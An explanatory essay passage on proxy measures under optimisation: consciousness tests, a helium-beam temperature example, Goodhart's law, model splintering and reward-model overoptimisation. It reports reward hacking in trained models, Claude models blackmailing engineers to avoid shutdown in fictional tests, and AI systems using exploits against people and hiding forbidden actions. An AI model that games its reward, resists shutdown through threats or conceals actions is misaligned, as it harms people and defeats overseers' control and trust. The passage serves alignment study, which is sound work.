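Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that disabling a silent neuron could change a person's experience, as in Maudlin's puzzle about the unused connection. But the parts of the brain that control speech would work as before, so the person would describe the experience in the same way. If perfect silicon replacements took the place of the person's neurons, the description would also stay the same, even if the experience changed.

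An imperfect replacement could be more informative. Suppose doctors replaced a small damaged area of the brain with chips that copied the firing of its cells, and patients reported that part of their experience was missing. This would suggest that something besides firing matters, as Seth expects. Reports of normal experience would favour functionalism, though only weakly if most of the brain was still living tissue.

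Seth also describes ways to measure whether microscopic details improve predictions of a system's large-scale activity. If these details added nothing to predictions of brain activity, functionalists would have a better case for ignoring the tissue. If they added a great deal, a simulation without them would be a poor copy even by functionalist standards.

IIT's supporters would first need a version of $\Phi$ that applies to real matter. They could then commit to a formula before testing it on cases of sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, including patients who seemed unconscious but later described what they had experienced. If the formula sorted these cases correctly where rival theories failed, that would be good evidence for it in humans.

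All these tests involve living brains, so the results would apply more safely to other mammals than to robots. A robot's statement that it was in pain would be weak evidence if its designers had trained it on people's descriptions of pain.

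## Whether the physical condition holds under optimisation

If researchers found a physical condition for pain that agreed with every patient's report, an agent told to reduce pain would look for the states that scored best on it. Those states might resemble nothing the researchers had tested, like the grids of logic gates that score highly on integrated information. A physical condition for temperature can fail in the same way, even though physicists understand temperature far better than pain.

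### A beam of helium

According to the gas formula, a helium atom at 300 kelvins (27 °C) has a mean kinetic energy $\bar{E}$ of about $6.2 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Its mass $m$ is about $6.65 \times 10^{-27}$ kg, so it has this much energy when it moves at

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2\bar{E}}{m}} \approx 1{,}370\ \text{m/s}$$

In a bottle of helium at 300 K, the atoms move in every direction at a range of speeds. A beam in which every atom flies the same way at 1,370 m/s has the same mean energy, so the gas formula also gives it a temperature of 300 K. But to someone flying alongside, the atoms would hardly be moving, and the beam would have a temperature near absolute zero.

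The formula works for bottles because almost every way of sharing out that energy among the atoms is disorderly. At equilibrium, an atom has about 1 chance in 13,000 of moving within one degree of any given direction. The chance that 100 atoms all do so is about 1 in $10^{412}$, and a bottle holds far more than 100 atoms, so physicists can safely ignore beams when they study gas in bottles. But an agent that picks a microstate for its score isn't drawing one at random, so the rarity of beams doesn't rule them out.

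For modest scores, the agent would use a heater, since that is easier than a beam. No solid container could survive at 10,000 K, but a bottle of room-temperature helium in low Earth orbit moves at about 7,800 m/s, so the formula gives the helium a temperature of about 10,000 K. An agent that wanted a score that high would do better to launch the gas than to heat it. The formula therefore matches what people mean by "hot" only while heating is the easiest way to raise the score.

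Measuring velocities relative to the gas as a whole corrects the formula for the rocket and the beam, as it does for a thrown bottle. But the agent could then send two beams through each other in opposite directions. Their average velocity is zero, so the corrected formula gives 300 K again, although each beam is cold. (In a dense gas, collisions would soon turn this motion into heat, but in a thin enough gas the beams would pass through each other.) A spinning bottle needs another correction. The definition in terms of entropy and energy avoids all these errors because it applies only at equilibrium and holds the system's overall motion and rotation fixed, so an agent with that definition would have to heat the helium.

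### How search finds the errors

A condition can be almost perfectly accurate and still mislead an agent that searches widely. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The condition overrates one plan in a million by 10 and scores the rest correctly. Across randomly chosen plans, the correlation between score and true value is 0.99995, and someone who checked a thousand of them would almost certainly find no mistakes.

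The agent looks at some number of random plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Plans examined | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 |
| 1 million | 2.0 |
| 10 million | 1.5 |
| 100 million | 2.5 |

At first, searching more plans raises the true value of the plan the agent chooses. But a million plans have a 63% chance of including at least one overrated plan, and an overrated plan nearly always gets the top score, so the true value falls. As the search grows further, the agent chooses the best of the overrated plans, and the true value slowly rises again. With a perfect condition, the plan chosen from 100 million would have had a true value of about 5.7.

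Errors in a measure don't always mislead optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a measure which overrates everything by the same amount still ranks everything correctly, so no amount of search turns up a bad choice. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the things that optimisation selects. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that further optimisation can be useless for the true goal or harmful to it, depending on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. The gas formula looks like a bad case, since a faster rocket always produces a larger error.

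### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind this in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them in its discussion of agents that are part of the world they act on.

The mildest form is regressional Goodhart. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get players who are good on average, but less outstanding than their heights suggest, because height and skill are imperfectly correlated. The coach can allow for this by expecting less. The helium beam is an example of extremal Goodhart, in which the search leaves the range where the correlation held. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate, because the change can be sudden.

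In causal Goodhart, the sign and the goal are correlated, but producing the sign doesn't produce the goal. For example, an agent might fill vats with DNA instead of making organisms. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with a different goal. If the first agent paid suppliers for hot gas and measured heat by the formula, a supplier who knew this could sell it cold gas on a fast train.

### When the features of a concept come apart

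A helium beam does have some of the effects of heat, such as melting a block of ice that it hits. In a bottle of hot gas, disorderly motion, high kinetic energy and the ability to melt ice all occur together, so people who have only dealt with bottles have never had to say which of the three they care about. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong named this problem model splintering. A concept that is clear in a simple model becomes unclear when a more detailed model separates features that used to go together.

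He defines it roughly as follows. Let $R$ be a goal in the simple model, and let $q$ turn a detailed description $e$ into a simple one by leaving out the extra features. A goal $R^*$ in the detailed model is an extension of the old one if

$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every case that the simple model covers. The goal has splintered if several natural extensions fit those cases but disagree about others.

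In one of his examples, a factory makes only red cubes and blue eggs, and a robot's goal is to have as many red objects as possible. A more detailed model also records shape. For any weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the goal

$$R^*_w = w \times (\text{red objects}) + (1 - w) \times (\text{cubes})$$

gives the same total as the old goal for everything the factory has made. A red egg would add 1 to the total if $w$ is 1, and nothing if $w$ is 0. A robot with $w$ set to one half might find that painting eggs costs less than moulding cubes, and paint them all.

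People who came across carbon-14 and chimpanzees faced a similar choice. Here the agent creates the awkward case itself, and its theory of physics doesn't have to change. It could fully understand red eggs from the start.

### Optimising against learned goals

Programmers might hope to avoid these problems by training a network to recognise what they want instead of writing a formula. AI companies already do this on a large scale. They train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

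*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the standard experiment on optimising a language model against a reward model. A fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges, so the researchers always knew the true score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose with the square root of the language model's divergence from its original behaviour, then declined. Causal Goodhart can produce errors of this kind. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model then writes longer answers that are no more informative. The researchers in the 2022 study didn't expect their models to manipulate the reward deliberately, and they warned that their results might not apply to systems that could.

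The pattern doesn't depend on a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also finds it in methods that train directly on people's preferences, and in systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the best score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a silly error in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

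Stating the goal in words doesn't prevent the problem either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on language models trained to satisfy written lists of criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, a separate gold score rose with the training score until about step 240, where it peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training score climbed to 72%, widening the gap between them from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

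*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a worse case in law. Reinforcement learning made a legal reasoning model much better at earning its reward, but its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 cases it hadn't seen in training. It got 141 cases wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Meanwhile, its answers became about 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and a measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

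A falling gold score gives researchers some warning, but a success rate can rise while one kind of failure also becomes more common. This happened in *CriticHack* (2026), where robots learned from a reward model that judged images. The researchers saw both trends because they checked the simulator's state instead of relying on the reward. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that training was going well.

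These experiments suggest that stating a goal in higher-level terms doesn't protect it from optimisation, but the damage varies a lot. The medical model finished only a few points below its peak, while the legal model finished worse than it was before training.

### Rewarding a concept inside the network

Another option is to use a concept the model already has. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains a language model to make factually correct claims, using probes of a network's internal activity as the reward. A more flexible reward model can fit the same limited labels in many ways, some of which will fail on new cases. A probe is simpler, so it should have fewer ways to fail.

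Training could change the network's activity until the probe no longer detects the concept. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that this depends on the training method. The original probes could still detect toxicity in a model trained on pairs of better and worse responses, but they detected it less reliably in a model trained to imitate examples. Using several probes at once helped only a little. New probes trained after the optimisation were consistently accurate, so the model still represented toxicity in a form that a simple probe could detect.

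This is encouraging, since the concept survived even where the original detector failed. But someone has to keep updating the detector. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes that stay fixed during training with probes that are continuously updated. Updating a probe requires correct labels for the new cases. These are easy to get for toxicity, because people can easily recognise a toxic sentence, but they would be much harder to get for deception, or for pain in an unfamiliar kind of creature.

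### How far trained values carry

An agent that optimises hard will end up in unfamiliar situations, so it also matters whether values learned in one setting hold in very different ones. In tests with fictional ethical dilemmas, some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to fix this.

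Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and in which the AI behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

Conversations in which Claude advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma worked better. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice matched the result of about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better on a separate audit. In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

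The advice and documents, which explained what made some actions better than others, generalised further than the examples, which covered particular cases. The difference resembles the one between a principle that generates realizers and a list of them. This is some of the best evidence for teaching goals in higher-level terms.

Improvements made by optimising a score can carry over to situations the score didn't cover. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that did well on safety benchmarks covering ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations used to test for bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

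Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. It sets out priorities and does not report an experiment, but it draws on experience with newer models.

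The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training generalised and some didn't, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. None of their tests included an optimiser searching for the situations in which Claude's values were weakest. Good results on scenarios written by researchers are weaker evidence about what such a search would find.

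### Searching less

One response is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, so an agent could pick at random from the best 1% of plans instead of taking the single best one. Such an agent, called a quantilizer, is at most 100 times as likely to pick any given plan as a random draw from all plans would be. In the earlier example, its chance of picking an overrated plan would be about 1 in 10,000.

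The average true value would be about 2.7, less than half of what a perfect condition could find with 100 million plans. The risk also accumulates, so an agent that made 10,000 such choices would have a 63% chance of picking at least one overrated plan. The protection also depends on the starting plans being mostly safe. If they are the plans that people ordinarily make, the agent will rarely do anything bizarre, but it is also unlikely to find a new treatment for pain.

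### Staying near familiar states

AI developers more often let the system optimise but penalise it for departing from its original behaviour. *CriticHack* uses a known formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of an outcome $x$, $r(x)$ is its score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a convincing fake starts out a million times less likely than a real success but scores 2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, its odds relative to the real success rise by a factor of about 7, so it stays very rare. With $\beta = 0.1$, they rise by a factor of about 485 million, which makes the fake 485 times as likely as the real success. A strong penalty suppresses genuine improvements just as much, because the formula depends on an outcome's score and not on why it scored well.

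Even a small departure from a model's original behaviour can be harmful. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 cases fell from 0.50 to 0.33 between training steps 15 and 45, although the divergence was still only about 0.007.

Armstrong considered penalising an agent for making the world unlike the cases in which it had learned its goal, but thought this would almost certainly be too restrictive. If all the people in those cases shared some feature, the penalty would apply to any world containing someone who lacked it, and it could even apply because the date was different.

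### Keeping several definitions

The agent could also keep every definition that fits the known cases and judge each plan by the lowest score any of them gives. The helium beam would then score badly if any definition required disorderly motion. For learned goals, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a common version of this, training several reward models to estimate how uncertain a score is. Using several models won't help if they have all learned the same mistake from the same data.

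Results from image classifiers are somewhat encouraging. A tiny change to a picture of a dog can make an ordinary classifier label it a cat, while people still see a dog. Researchers can train classifiers to resist such changes. When they alter a picture until one of these classifiers labels it a cat, the picture tends to look like a cat to people too. Optimisation still pushes pictures to the edge of the classifier's category, but that edge is closer to where people would put it.

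Caution also has a drawback for an agent whose goal is to reduce pain. The agent would have to use the highest estimate that any of its definitions gives, because the risk is overlooking something that suffers. If one definition counted simple circuits, the agent might spend most of its effort on them. Armstrong would have the agent ask people whenever its definitions disagree. That would waste less effort than always assuming the worst, but people are slow to answer and may not know, and the agent will miss any case on which all its definitions make the same mistake.

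### A test with a known answer

Temperature would make a good test of these ideas, because physicists can check the results. Researchers could train a network to estimate the temperature of a simulated gas, using only ordinary gases at equilibrium as examples. They would then run increasingly powerful searches for the states that the network rates hottest, and similar searches for the states that score highest on the kinetic-energy formula. Finally, they would use the entropy definition of temperature to check which of these states were really hot, counting any state without a well-defined temperature as a failure.

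If the network stayed accurate as the search grew a millionfold, while the formula led to beams and rockets, that would be good evidence for learned goals. If both failed at about the same point, programmers would have more reason to rely on the precautions. The researchers could repeat the search with each precaution and measure how much real heat the agent gave up. They should also record each kind of failure separately, since the robots in *CriticHack* improved on average while one of their failures became more common.
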